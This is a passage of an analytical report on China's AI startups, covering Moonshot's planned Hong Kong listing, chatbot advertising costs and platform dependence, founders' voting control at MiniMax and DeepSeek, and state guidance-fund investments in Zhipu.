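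Cash was nevertheless one of two reasons given a week later for a possible second listing in Shanghai. The other was the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong, Ruberry reported. A Shanghai listing would also give Moonshot access to mainland investors but would need separate approval there.

In July, people close to Moonshot thought it could list before the end of 2026. By October the target had slipped to the first quarter of 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, added that preliminary talks with investors could begin that month. In mid-November Moonshot was still moving investors' stakes from its Cayman Islands parent to its Chinese company, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sacra summarizes.

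In early December 2026 Moonshot was still private and needed regulators' approval to list. American accusations could complicate the sale of its shares. A White House official said in July that Moonshot had trained K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and in September Anthropic accused it of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models without permission. According to Sacra, Moonshot had not publicly answered Anthropic's accusation.

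Moonshot would have to name its large shareholders and disclose any important legal claims in a published prospectus, which should therefore give Alibaba's exact stake and may show what happened in the arbitration. Selling $3 billion of new shares at a $50 billion valuation would reduce each existing stake by about 6% of its current size. Even on the lowest estimate of its stake, Alibaba would stay above the 10% threshold for disclosing Moonshot's cloud purchases from Alibaba.

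## Reaching users: advertising costs and dependence on the platforms

Moonshot spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024, by Sacra's estimate, equal to a third of its funding round that August. Alibaba had given it cash and computing, and Tencent had given cash, but neither is known to have offered Kimi a place in the apps that most Chinese people use every day. Moonshot had to find its own users, often by buying ads from companies with rival chatbots.

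### How people find a chatbot

The quickest way to get users for a chatbot is to buy ads on apps such as Douyin, WeChat, the video site Bilibili or the social app Xiaohongshu. People who tap an ad usually go to an app store to download the chatbot. Google's store doesn't operate in China, so Android users mostly use stores run by phone makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo.

Phone makers can also build an assistant into their phones. StepFun supplies models to Honor, Oppo and ZTE, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025), but ZTE launched a phone with ByteDance's assistant in December 2025.

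A platform can put its chatbot inside an app that people already have. Users can message Doubao in Douyin as they would a person, and Yuanbao is available in WeChat. Someone who asks Qwen for milk tea can choose a shop, order and pay through Alipay without leaving the chat, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026).

Startups without such apps can hope for word of mouth. In March 2024, Moonshot upgraded Kimi to read up to two million Chinese characters at once. TechNode (2024) reported that visits quadrupled that month to 12.6 million, second only to Baidu's Ernie. Moonshot was already advertising, so the upgrade may not explain all of the growth. Moonshot also lost its advantage within a month, when Alibaba announced a limit of 10 million characters, according to Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty*.

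A startup that advertises on Douyin pays ByteDance, which owns the rival chatbot Doubao. ByteDance can spend that money promoting Doubao, and when it advertises Doubao on Douyin, it gives up only what another advertiser would have paid for the slot. The platforms' owners can also use their own content in their chatbots. Tencent's Yuanbao uses articles published on WeChat and Doubao uses ByteDance's news service, while Kimi relies more on official information and outside media, Fu writes.

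### The advertising contest of 2024

Early in 2024 Moonshot was paying 12–13 yuan for each new Kimi user and spending at least 200,000 yuan a day, enough to gain about 16,000 users. It concentrated its advertising on Bilibili, which is popular with students and young professionals. Later that year, each registered user from Bilibili cost at least 30 yuan, according to media reports cited by Fu.

Zhipu and MiniMax struggled to match the prices Moonshot paid for advertising. ByteDance could afford to, and it bought the search keyword "Kimi" on Bilibili to promote its own chatbot, Doubao, to people looking for Moonshot's. Zhipu moved its advertising to other sites, including Weibo.

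Jiang's *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads* reports the best-known spending figures, which come from the marketing analytics firm AppGrowing. *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (Zhang, 2025) gives an estimate for October 2024.

| Period | Advertiser | Estimated spending (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | ByteDance, on AI products | 200 |
| July–September 2024 | Moonshot | 150 |
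| July–September 2024 | All AI companies | Over 500 |
| October 2024 | Moonshot, on Kimi | 199 |

AppGrowing estimates spending from advertising prices, user numbers and the platforms' earnings, without seeing the companies' bills, and describes its results as "for reference" only. The October figure is less reliable. It would mean that Moonshot spent more in one month than in the previous three, and Zhang calls it about a tenth of the shopping app Pinduoduo's 1.159 billion yuan, when it is actually 17%.

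Many people who tried Kimi used it only occasionally. By Fu's figures, about 4 million visitors made 24 million visits in July 2024, an average of six each. Moonshot didn't publish its retention rate, the proportion of new users still active after a given time, but Sun (2024) reported that Yang Zhilin called retention "crucial" that November.

### When a new user loses money

The acquisition cost of a user is the money spent on advertising divided by the number of new users it brings. A user's lifetime value is the profit, before advertising costs, that a company makes from that person for as long as they stay. If the lifetime value is lower than the acquisition cost, the company loses money on each user it gains through advertising.

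Suppose a startup pays 30 yuan per user, as Moonshot did on Bilibili. Of its users, 4% subscribe at 40 yuan a month, which averages 1.6 yuan across all users, and answering questions costs 0.6 yuan per user. If a fifth of the users leave each month, the average user stays for five months:

Lifetime value = (1.6 − 0.6) × 5 = 5 yuan

The startup loses 25 yuan on each new user. To break even, it would have to keep the average user for 30 months, or for about a year if it paid 12–13 yuan to acquire each one.

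Kimi's position in 2024 was worse because it had no subscriptions. Moonshot tried giving users priority at busy times if they tipped 5.2 to 399 yuan, but Fu thought this was more a test of willingness to pay than a business model. Users who never tipped added to Moonshot's computing costs without bringing in any revenue.

DeepSeek's results also show how little revenue a chatbot user can bring in. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* cites a report that DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times its total for 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan. DeepSeek had 81.6 million weekly users by the end of 2025, according to QuestMobile figures in Sun (2026), so it earned about 0.6 yuan per weekly user for the whole year, before computing costs.

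A platform can also earn money from the same user in other ways. If each user in the example bought an extra 100 yuan of goods a month through the chatbot, and the platform kept 5%, the monthly profit would rise from 1 yuan to 6. The lifetime value would then be 30 yuan, enough to cover the advertisement.

Moonshot had other reasons to pay for new users. Fu points out that rising traffic reassured its investors and that users' conversations supplied training data. Those benefits could justify some losses, but only while investors kept covering those losses.

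### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 Moonshot stopped its advertising campaigns. Zhang reported that every tiger except StepFun had recently reduced or paused its own. People familiar with Moonshot's decision said that DeepSeek's sudden fame had made the public curious about AI apps, so Kimi was growing without advertisements. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek's Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* reports that the explanation inside the company was "external factors and internal strategic changes".

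Any growth Kimi had on its own didn't last. Its monthly users fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025, Caixin Global reported, a drop of 73%. Even Sacra's lower starting figure implies that Kimi lost more than half its users.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the end of advertising, because DeepSeek was attracting users at the same time. DeepSeek reached 35 million daily users by February. At the end of 2025, its app was second to Doubao and had almost four times as many weekly users as Tencent's Yuanbao. DeepSeek is the best evidence that a startup with a good enough model can reach the public without a platform's help, though none of the six tigers has done so on that scale.

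Losing most of its users did Moonshot little harm. It put 80% of its effort into developing models, according to Caixin Global, and its annualised revenue roughly tripled between March and June 2026. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Moonshot was so short of computing capacity that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers, and more advertising would have brought in people it couldn't serve.

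### The platforms' own promotions

While the startups cut back, the platforms' chatbots grew. Doubao had 172 million monthly users by December 2025. Caixin Global attributes its success partly to traffic from Douyin and partly to its handling of images and sound as well as text. In October, ByteDance connected Doubao to Douyin's shopping services to show users products to buy.

Connecting a chatbot to a popular app evidently doesn't guarantee it a large audience. Tencent added DeepSeek's model to its Yuanbao chatbot in early 2025 and connected Yuanbao to WeChat, which has more than a billion monthly users. Yuanbao had 33 million monthly users that September, according to Caixin Global (2026), so at most about 3% of WeChat's users were using it.

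Alibaba relaunched its chatbot as Qwen in November 2025 and began linking it to shopping, travel and payments. By early 2026 it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to the Asia Society. Alibaba then budgeted 3 billion yuan ($430 million) for a Lunar New Year promotion, while Tencent budgeted 1 billion for Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million for Ernie. The Information reported that ByteDance gave away cash and 100,000 prizes, including robots and electric cars. Morgan Stanley estimated that the leading apps spent more than $1.1 billion on the holiday, 11 times what Moonshot spent on advertising in all of 2024.

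From 6 February Alibaba gave people who downloaded Qwen a 25-yuan coupon to spend on Taobao Flash Sale, its rapid-delivery service, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*. People placed 10 million orders within nine hours, and the app crashed. After six days Alibaba counted more than 120 million orders, KrASIA's *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* reports. If every order had used a full coupon, the campaign would have consumed its entire budget:

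120 million × 25 yuan = 3 billion yuan

Alibaba's coupon was worth slightly less than Moonshot had paid to gain a user through advertising on Bilibili, another company's platform. The coupon also brought customers to Alibaba's own delivery service.

Qwen had 73.5 million users on 7 February, according to QuestMobile, and Doubao later peaked at more than 144 million daily users. Usage of Qwen, Doubao and Yuanbao fell after the holiday. One delivery driver told Michigan Public that he had tried Qwen once, for the free tea, and then gone back to Doubao. But Qwen kept many of its new users, since it was still among China's three most-used AI apps in March.

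Tencent could also restrict Alibaba's promotion. It blocked the Qwen giveaway's links in WeChat, citing rules against enticing people to share content, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Tencent had already applied the same rule to its own chatbot, Yuanbao, so the block was not necessarily an attack on a rival. On 4 February it stopped Yuanbao's red-envelope links, which offered holiday cash gifts, from opening directly in WeChat (Huang, *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*, 2026). Yuanbao nevertheless kept its place inside WeChat, an advantage Qwen didn't have.

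Industry insiders told Fu that for a time in 2024 ByteDance's Douyin had almost "banned" advertisements for other companies' AI apps. Fu doesn't name the insiders or give exact dates. If the account is right, a startup could hardly advertise to Douyin's audience during that time, even if it was willing to pay a competitor.

### Do shareholders bring users?

A platform could help a startup it has invested in by recommending the startup's app, using its models or selling access to them. The best figures are for MiniMax, which sells Alibaba access to its models through an application programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the customer pays according to use.

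| Period | MiniMax's API sales to Alibaba | Share of MiniMax's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41,376 | 1.2% |
| 2024 | $33,284 | 0.1% |
| 2025 | $341,244 | 0.4% |
| First half of 2026 | $501,704 | 0.4% |

These sales are tiny, given that Alibaba has owned more than a tenth of MiniMax since at least June 2024. In 2025 MiniMax spent more than 200 times as much on Alibaba's cloud as Alibaba spent on MiniMax's models.

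MiniMax expects this to change. In August 2026 it proposed raising the annual caps on its sales to Alibaba from $0.65 million to $7.5 million for 2026, from $1 million to $22 million for 2027 and from $1.5 million to $33 million for 2028. It said Alibaba would use its speech models in digital media and build its text models into Alibaba's software, and that the two companies would jointly develop products for particular industries.

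Alibaba may buy much less than the caps allow. To reach $7.5 million in 2026, it would have to buy 14 times as much in the second half of the year as in the first. Even $33 million would be about 4% of MiniMax's annualised revenue in August 2026, which LatePost puts at more than $800 million. The sales may also do little to make MiniMax better known, because people who hear its voices in an Alibaba app may never learn that MiniMax made them.

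Alibaba offers Kimi K3 on Model Studio (Bailian in Chinese) and shares the revenue with Moonshot, according to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026). Amazon, which has no known stake in Moonshot, agreed to similar terms, so Moonshot probably didn't need Alibaba as a shareholder to get them. Model Studio reaches developers rather than shoppers, and Alibaba isn't known to have put Kimi in Taobao, Alipay or the Qwen app.

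Tencent's behaviour fits even less well with the idea that shareholders give startups access to users. When it wanted a better model for Yuanbao in early 2025, it chose DeepSeek, although it already owned shares in five of the tigers and didn't invest in DeepSeek until more than a year later. In March 2026, Tencent also launched ClawBot, a contact that connects WeChat to an outside AI agent, OpenClaw, Gordon reported.

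Xiaohongshu may be an exception. It is a Moonshot shareholder and had offered startups promotion in exchange for shares, though it isn't clear whether Moonshot accepted such a deal. If Moonshot did get special treatment, that didn't keep rivals off the platform, since Doubao and Ernie were the dominant AI advertisers there a year later, according to Zhang.

Platforms with their own chatbots have little reason to help startups reach users, since they keep all the profit from their own chatbots but only a fraction of what a startup earns.

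### Selling to developers and abroad

A startup can avoid paying for app users by selling access to its models through an API, but in China it faces the same competitors in that market. ByteDance had 37.5% of it in the first half of 2025, followed by Alibaba and Baidu, Caixin Global reported. The whole market was worth only 1.29 billion yuan. In May 2024, the platforms cut their prices so far that gross margins on running models fell from over 60% to below zero, according to executives cited by Fu. The platforms could hope to recover the losses through their cloud businesses, which the startups didn't have.

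AI startups can reduce their dependence on the platforms by selling to foreign customers. MiniMax earned 70% of its 2025 revenue abroad, or about $55 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's models have users at American companies, including the delivery company DoorDash and Cursor, which makes software for programmers. Cursor demonstrated the quality of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by building its Composer 2 model on it, but Moonshot got little credit at first because Cursor didn't disclose this until users noticed.

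Cursor could do this because Moonshot's models are open-weight, so other companies can download them and run them on their own chips. An analyst told Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that this makes available computing capacity that others have already paid for. That is a large advantage for a company as short of chips as Moonshot. The American companies Fireworks AI and Together AI host Kimi models, and in July 2026 Fireworks made K3 available to Microsoft's cloud customers, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

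Developers have difficulty getting paid when other companies run their models. In August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3-related services, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It had reportedly outlined similar terms to other large users of the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few customers can afford to run it themselves, which gives the cloud companies most of the access to business customers.

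If a cloud company sold $100 million of access to K3 and paid Moonshot the full 30%, Moonshot would receive $30 million without supplying any computing power. Moonshot would earn the same gross profit by selling $100 million of access directly at a 30% margin, but it would need the chips to run the model.

On 21 September, Amazon's model service, Bedrock, added K3, and the revenue-sharing arrangement took effect. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* calls it the first of its kind between a Chinese model company and the three largest global clouds. The revenue split isn't public. Questions still unresolved in August included who could see customers' data and how Moonshot could verify the usage that determined its payments.

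These deals reduce Moonshot's need for Chinese platforms but put American companies in a similar position between Moonshot and its customers. Google, for example, sells its own Gemini models. The US government could also cut off this route to customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's performance came from its own changes to the model's design, not from copying another company's model.

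## What the stakes control: votes, board seats, dilution and lock-ups

Alibaba and Tencent have done little to bring users to the startups they part-own, and the best-documented cases suggest that their shares give them little influence over how the founders run the companies. Before MiniMax listed in January 2026, Alibaba held 13.66% of its shares but only 3.64% of the votes. Tencent has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek but has no votes there.

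### Investors' rights before a listing

Investors in a private startup usually negotiate rights that go beyond voting. MiniMax gave its private investors most of the common ones:

| Right | What it lets an investor do |
|---|---|
| Director appointment | Put a representative on the board |
| Information | Receive confidential reports |
| Pre-emption | Buy enough of each new round to keep its percentage |
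| First refusal | Buy shares that another shareholder wants to sell, before an outsider can |
| Co-sale | Sell some of its own shares alongside another shareholder, on the same terms |
| Redemption | Make the company buy back its shares in agreed circumstances |
| Liquidation preference | Get its money back first if the company is sold or closes |

A veto over major decisions lets an investor stop a plan but not impose one. MiniMax's published list includes no vetoes, though it isn't exhaustive. Moonshot hasn't published the rights attached to Alibaba's preferred shares, so outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba could block a sale.

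Redemption rights let investors demand their money back, typically if a startup fails to list by an agreed date, which can put a founder under heavy pressure. MiniMax had raised about $1.56 billion privately by December 2025 and had spent about 30% of it. If all its investors had been able to redeem at once, it would have owed them more than it had left. The investors suspended these rights just before MiniMax first applied to list in June 2025, but didn't cancel them, so they could presumably have revived them if the application had failed.

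Pre-emption matters most to an investor that wants to keep or build its influence, and Alibaba seems not to have used it. Alibaba held 15.66% of MiniMax in June 2024. MiniMax then raised $123.5 million at a post-money valuation of $3.12 billion and $390.4 million at $4.24 billion. If Alibaba bought nothing in either round, its stake would have become:

15.66% × (1 − 123.5 / 3,123.5) × (1 − 390.4 / 4,240.4) = 13.66%

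That is exactly what it held before the listing. Alibaba could easily have afforded the $80 million or so it would have cost to keep 15.66%, and an investor seeking control would probably have paid it.

All these rights ended when MiniMax listed. Hong Kong's exchange generally doesn't allow early investors to keep special rights that public shareholders lack. If Moonshot lists there, Alibaba should lose whatever special rights it has in that company too.

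### Why 13.66% of the shares carried 3.64% of the votes

MiniMax adopted weighted voting rights in July 2023. Until then, Yan Junjie owned about 46% of the shares and his co-founder Yun Yeyi, the chief operating officer, owned about 5%. Together they held a bare majority, which they would soon have lost as the company sold new shares. Under the new structure, most of the founders' shares carried ten votes each and everyone else's carried one.

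Just before the listing, MiniMax had 85.76 million ten-vote shares and 194.30 million one-vote shares, including the investors' preferred shares. The total number of votes was:

(85.76 million × 10) + 194.30 million = 1,051.9 million

Alibaba's 38.25 million shares carried one vote each, which gives its two percentages:

38.25 / 280.06 = 13.66% of the shares

38.25 / 1,051.9 = 3.64% of the votes

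The same arithmetic shows how far the founders' votes outweighed those of all the outside investors:

| Shareholder, December 2025 | Shares | Votes | Representatives on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies controlled by Yan | 28.2% | 74.9% | Yan himself |
| Company controlled by Yun | 2.5% | 6.7% | Yun herself |
| Alibaba | 13.7% | 3.6% | 1 |
| miHoYo | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1 |
| Tencent | 2.6% | 0.7% | None |
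| All others | 46.6% | 12.4% | |

MiniMax's board has nine directors, of whom four are executives, three are independent and two represent investors, according to the company. Alibaba's director, Chen Yingjie, has one vote in nine and owes his duty to MiniMax, not to Alibaba. The games company miHoYo also has a seat, though it holds less than half as many shares as Alibaba, so the size of a stake doesn't seem to have determined who got a seat.

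Alibaba's seat is also less secure than it was before MiniMax listed. Its contractual right to appoint a director ended with the listing, and shareholders elect ordinary directors under the normal voting rules. According to WireScreen, Yan held 72.1% of the votes at the time of the listing. Yan can therefore decide whether Alibaba's representative stays.

Every share, including the founders', has only one vote on changes to MiniMax's articles or the rights of a class of shares, the choice of auditors and independent directors, and a voluntary winding-up. Yan had about 26% of these votes after the listing, according to Yicai's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*. Yicai also gives Alibaba 15%, but that was its stake in June 2025, before MiniMax's last private round.

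Companies listed in Hong Kong normally need three-quarters of the votes cast to change their articles, so in January Yan could block a change alone. His stake has since fallen to 22.7% of the shares, which would still be enough to block a change unless more than 90% of the shares voted. Alibaba would need allies to do so at any meeting with a reasonable turnout.

The extra votes belong to the founders personally. Yan's shares lose them if he dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares, so Alibaba couldn't buy control of MiniMax from him. On the August 2026 share count, buying all of Yan's shares would give Alibaba 34% of the company but only about 29% of the votes, because Yun would still have her ten-vote shares. If Yan left the board and kept his shares, Alibaba's share of the votes would rise from about 3.7% to 9.6%, and Yan's would drop to 19%.

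### The Zhipu and MiniMax listings

Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $552 million | $619 million |
| Rise on the first day | 12.4% | 109% |
| Market value at first close | $7.4 billion | $13.5 billion |

The Zhipu figures come from Lv's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (2026), and the MiniMax figures come from Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026). Caixin's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) values MiniMax at only $9.2 billion, apparently because it used a price from early in the day's trading.

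Each company sold a stake of less than 10%, so neither listing threatened the control of the people in charge. Zhipu placed about 70% of its new shares with 11 cornerstone investors. It said it would spend 70% of the net proceeds on research and development.

Eight of Zhipu's leading shareholders act in concert, meaning that they have agreed to vote the same way. The company's prospectus puts their combined holding at 30.2%. That is well short of a majority, but many small shareholders don't vote. If 55% of Zhipu's other shares were voted, the same turnout as for MiniMax's one-vote shares in September 2026, the group would need only about one in nine of those votes to pass an ordinary resolution.

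The Zhipu group's control is more fragile than Yan's control of MiniMax because it depends on eight shareholders keeping to their agreement, and new share issues weaken it faster. In July 2026, MiniMax sold new shares equal to about a tenth of the enlarged company, which cut Yan's share of the votes from roughly 71% to 69%. A sale of the same relative size at Zhipu would cut the group's share from 30.2% to about 27%.

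A lock-up bars a shareholder from selling for a set period. MiniMax's founders accepted lock-ups of up to 24 months after the listing, and miHoYo and the venture firm IDG accepted up to 12 months. These periods may become shorter because MiniMax's 2025 revenue was above HK$250 million, the level at which the exchange can stop treating it as an early-stage company.

The restriction on Alibaba's older shares was much lighter. Under exchange guidance, MiniMax's four main qualifying investors, including Alibaba and Tencent, were expected to keep at least half of their combined investment for six months. That period ended in July 2026, and as of 26 August Alibaba still had all its shares.

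### How new shares diluted Alibaba

Alibaba bought $30 million of shares in MiniMax's listing, according to the website taibo.cn. That is consistent with the growth in its holding of 1.41 million shares, which would have cost HK$233 million ($30 million) at the offer price of HK$165. But to keep its 13.66% stake, Alibaba would have had to buy 13.66% of the new shares, for about $85 million.

| | MiniMax's shares (million) | Alibaba's shares (million) | Alibaba's stake | Alibaba's votes |
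|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 280.1 | 38.2 | 13.66% | 3.6% |
| After the January 2026 listing | About 309 | 39.7 | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| June 2026 | 313.6 | 39.7 | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | 349.2 | 39.7 | 11.36% | 3.7% |

The 2026 voting figures assume the founders have kept the ten-vote shares they had at the listing. The number of shares in the second row is estimated from the money raised.

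Most of the fall in Alibaba's stake came from MiniMax's July 2026 share sale, at HK$268 a share. To keep its stake at 12.6%, Alibaba would have had to spend about HK$1.2 billion ($154 million), around five times what it spent in January. Its pre-emption right had already lapsed, so MiniMax didn't have to offer it any of the new shares.

Alibaba's share of the ordinary votes was slightly higher in August than before the listing. When MiniMax listed, 5 million ten-vote shares became one-vote shares, while about 0.3 million changed the other way. This removed about 42 million votes from the total, which roughly offset the votes from the new shares. The dilution therefore reduced Alibaba's claim on MiniMax's future profits but not its voting power, except on the few matters decided by one vote per share.

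If holders exchange all of MiniMax's convertible bonds for shares, MiniMax will issue 19.4 million new shares and Alibaba's stake will fall further, to 10.8%.

Alibaba had an unusually strong say in one vote on dilution. In September 2026, MiniMax's shareholders voted on whether to let its directors issue more shares without first offering them to existing holders. The exchange's rules barred Yan from voting in favour because he was the controlling shareholder. With his votes excluded, Alibaba had about 12% of the total, more than three times its usual share.

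Alibaba apparently didn't use those votes to oppose the proposal. Even if every one-vote share had been voted, the 8.4% cast against it would have come to only about 23 million votes, far fewer than Alibaba's 39.7 million. Alibaba may have voted in favor or not voted, but it can't have voted its whole holding against the proposal.

### DeepSeek's investors have no votes

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave outside investors even less control. In June 2026 the company raised about 51 billion yuan. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that all of it, except roughly 1 billion yuan from the national AI fund, went into a limited partnership that Liang manages.

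Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested in DeepSeek through a limited partnership, in which the investors supply most of the money and the managing partner makes the decisions. The partnership appears on DeepSeek's register as a single shareholder, and Liang controls its votes. Tencent and CATL have a claim on part of the partnership's gains but no say in how it votes. Only the national AI fund received voting shares.

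Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's round. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) calls this a "controlling share", but it was about 40% of the money raised.

A person quoted by Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, thought Liang's leading role would ensure he still set the company's direction. The investment terms probably did more than his money to ensure this. Jiang puts DeepSeek's post-money valuation at about 400 billion yuan, so Liang's 20 billion yuan bought him 5% of the company. If Tencent and CATL had invested that 20 billion on the same terms, Liang would own 5 percentage points less of DeepSeek but control the same votes.

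DeepSeek used the same method in the autumn. A second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, now holds 17.265% of DeepSeek's operating company for 31 new partners, and 郑 reports that they have no votes either. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Liang's own company reduced its share of this partnership from 83.33% to 0.0001% but remains the managing partner. Liang therefore directs the votes on the partnership's entire stake in DeepSeek. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the details.

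Tencent supplied 9.5653% of the partnership's capital, so its look-through share of DeepSeek from this round is about 1.65% (9.5653% × 17.265%). CATL's three funds together have exactly the same share, and neither company gets voting rights from its share.

Liang's own economic stake has fallen. WireScreen calculated it at 81.6% in August 2026, and the new shares would have reduced it to:

81.6% × (1 − 0.173) = 67.5%

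But if he also directs the second partnership's 17.3%, he controls about 85% of the votes. The shares Tencent and others hold through the June partnership would raise that figure further. He can therefore sell a lot more of DeepSeek without losing control.

The five-year lock-up could keep the June investors from selling until 2031. If DeepSeek lists in 2027 as planned, public shareholders will be able to trade long before then. It isn't known whether the autumn investors accepted the same lock-up.

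The June investors can neither vote against a founder's decisions they dislike nor sell their shares, as minority shareholders usually can. They had reason not to expect quick profits when they invested. At an online meeting in May, Liang told them that DeepSeek wanted to work only on whatever would make its models more intelligent, a person told Jiang.

Investors accepted these terms because so many of them wanted a stake. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target for the second round, and its valuation before the new money was 510 billion yuan, 27% above its value after the June round. The partnership agreements aren't public, and they may also protect investors, perhaps by letting them replace Liang's company as manager in some circumstances, such as fraud.

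### Influence without votes

Alibaba probably has more influence over MiniMax as a supplier of computing than as a shareholder. If Alibaba delivered chips late, MiniMax might have to postpone training a model, and neither Yan, despite his votes, nor the board could do much about it.

Any company that rented MiniMax as much computing would have this influence, even without a stake, and it didn't lapse when MiniMax listed. Using it would cost Alibaba money, since MiniMax could move some of its cloud spending to other suppliers. There is no public sign that Alibaba has made such a threat.

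Board meetings can give an investor information that is hard to get elsewhere. Chen Yingjie, who runs part of Alibaba's investment business, attends MiniMax's board meetings, where directors would normally discuss budgets and product plans before they are public. His duty to MiniMax should stop him from passing its secrets to Alibaba's Qwen team.

DeepSeek's investors probably learn much less through their formal rights. Chinese law generally lets limited partners inspect their partnership's accounts, but those accounts may show little beyond the partnership's shares in DeepSeek. Liang may voluntarily tell investors more, as he did in May.

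An investor can also have influence because the startup may need its money again. If a large shareholder refuses to join the next round, other investors may suspect that it knows something bad about the company. Alibaba seems to have stayed out of MiniMax's last two private rounds, but new investors still paid more per share each time.

The platforms would have more leverage if money for AI companies became scarce. DeepSeek could choose its investors in 2026, but a startup that can't find other money may have to give a platform veto rights or board seats, or promise to use the platform's cloud. Yan has enough votes at MiniMax to defeat most proposals he dislikes, but the company would still need money to cover its losses.

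## State capital in the startups

A startup that can't find enough private money, or doesn't want to depend on a platform, can turn to the government. Public bodies have invested in at least five of the seven startups: Zhipu, Moonshot, StepFun, DeepSeek and Baichuan. Most of this money came through investment funds, and much of it carries no direct voting rights. The Chinese state has stronger ways to influence an AI developer than owning its shares.

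### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund is an investment fund that a government starts with public money to draw private money into industries or places it favours. The public money comes from a government budget or state-owned companies, and banks, insurers and private investors add the rest. Often the government's money goes first into a parent fund, which invests in smaller funds run by professional venture managers. These managers choose the startups and typically keep about a fifth of the profits.

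A city that invests in a fund usually wants some of the fund's money spent locally in return. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion yuan and requires the fund to invest 1.5 times the city's contribution in local companies. The fund must invest 300 million yuan locally and can invest the other 700 million anywhere. A startup from elsewhere may count as local if it opens a subsidiary in the city or moves its head office there. The city gets jobs, taxes and a well-known company, and possibly a profit on the shares.

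Officials can get into trouble for losing public money, so state investors often ask for a buy-back promise, which makes the investment partly a loan. The startup or its founder must buy back the shares if the startup doesn't list by an agreed date or, in some deals, if it leaves the city.

Zhipu seems to have made such a bargain with Tianjin. In October 2024 it set up a subsidiary in the city with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, and two months later a Tianjin fund completed an investment of exactly the same amount in Zhipu. Zhipu had also set up a Beijing subsidiary that September with 300 million yuan of registered capital, and in December a fund from Beijing's Daxing district invested exactly that amount in Zhipu. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but registered capital is money that the owner commits to pay in, so these figures don't show how much Zhipu spent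 in either place.

Beijing has tried to restrain this competition between cities. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments not to set up investment funds to attract companies, and encouraged them to lower or drop their local spending requirements.

Research on the performance of government guidance funds is mixed. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 funds by early 2020. The funds had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan but had raised only 4.76 trillion.

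*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds backed AI companies that looked weaker than those chosen by private funds but then improved more. Private investors often invested in these companies after the government did. Weaker companies have more room to improve, though, so their larger gains don't prove that officials are good at choosing companies.

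In a field experiment reported in *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) asked Chinese fund managers to rate invented profiles of investors, knowing that their answers would help match them with real investors. Private managers generally preferred investors without government ties, mainly because they feared political interference. The best-performing firms disliked government investors most. The managers were choosing investors for their funds, so the result only indirectly suggests why a strong startup might avoid government money.

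### Zhipu and its many cities

Zhipu has taken money from more local governments than any of the other startups is known to have. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from a group that included two Hangzhou state investors, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). Investments from Zhuhai, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai followed. Chengdu wanted to create Sichuan province's first major AI model, according to the full article, republished by Global Neighbours.

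| Investor | Investment completed or reported | Million yuan | Stake just before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's AI industry fund | November 2024, April 2025 | 400 | 2.0% |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund, Beijing | December 2024 | 500 | 2.1% |
| Daxing district fund, Beijing | December 2024 | 300 | 1.2% |
| Haihe fund, Tianjin | December 2024 | 950 | 3.9% |
| Hangzhou state investors | March 2025 | At most 625 | At most 2.6% |
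| Huafa Group, Zhuhai | March 2025 | 500 | 2.1% |
| Chengdu High-Tech Zone | March 2025 | 300 | 1.2% |
| Pudong fund, Shanghai | May 2025 | 500 | 2.1% |

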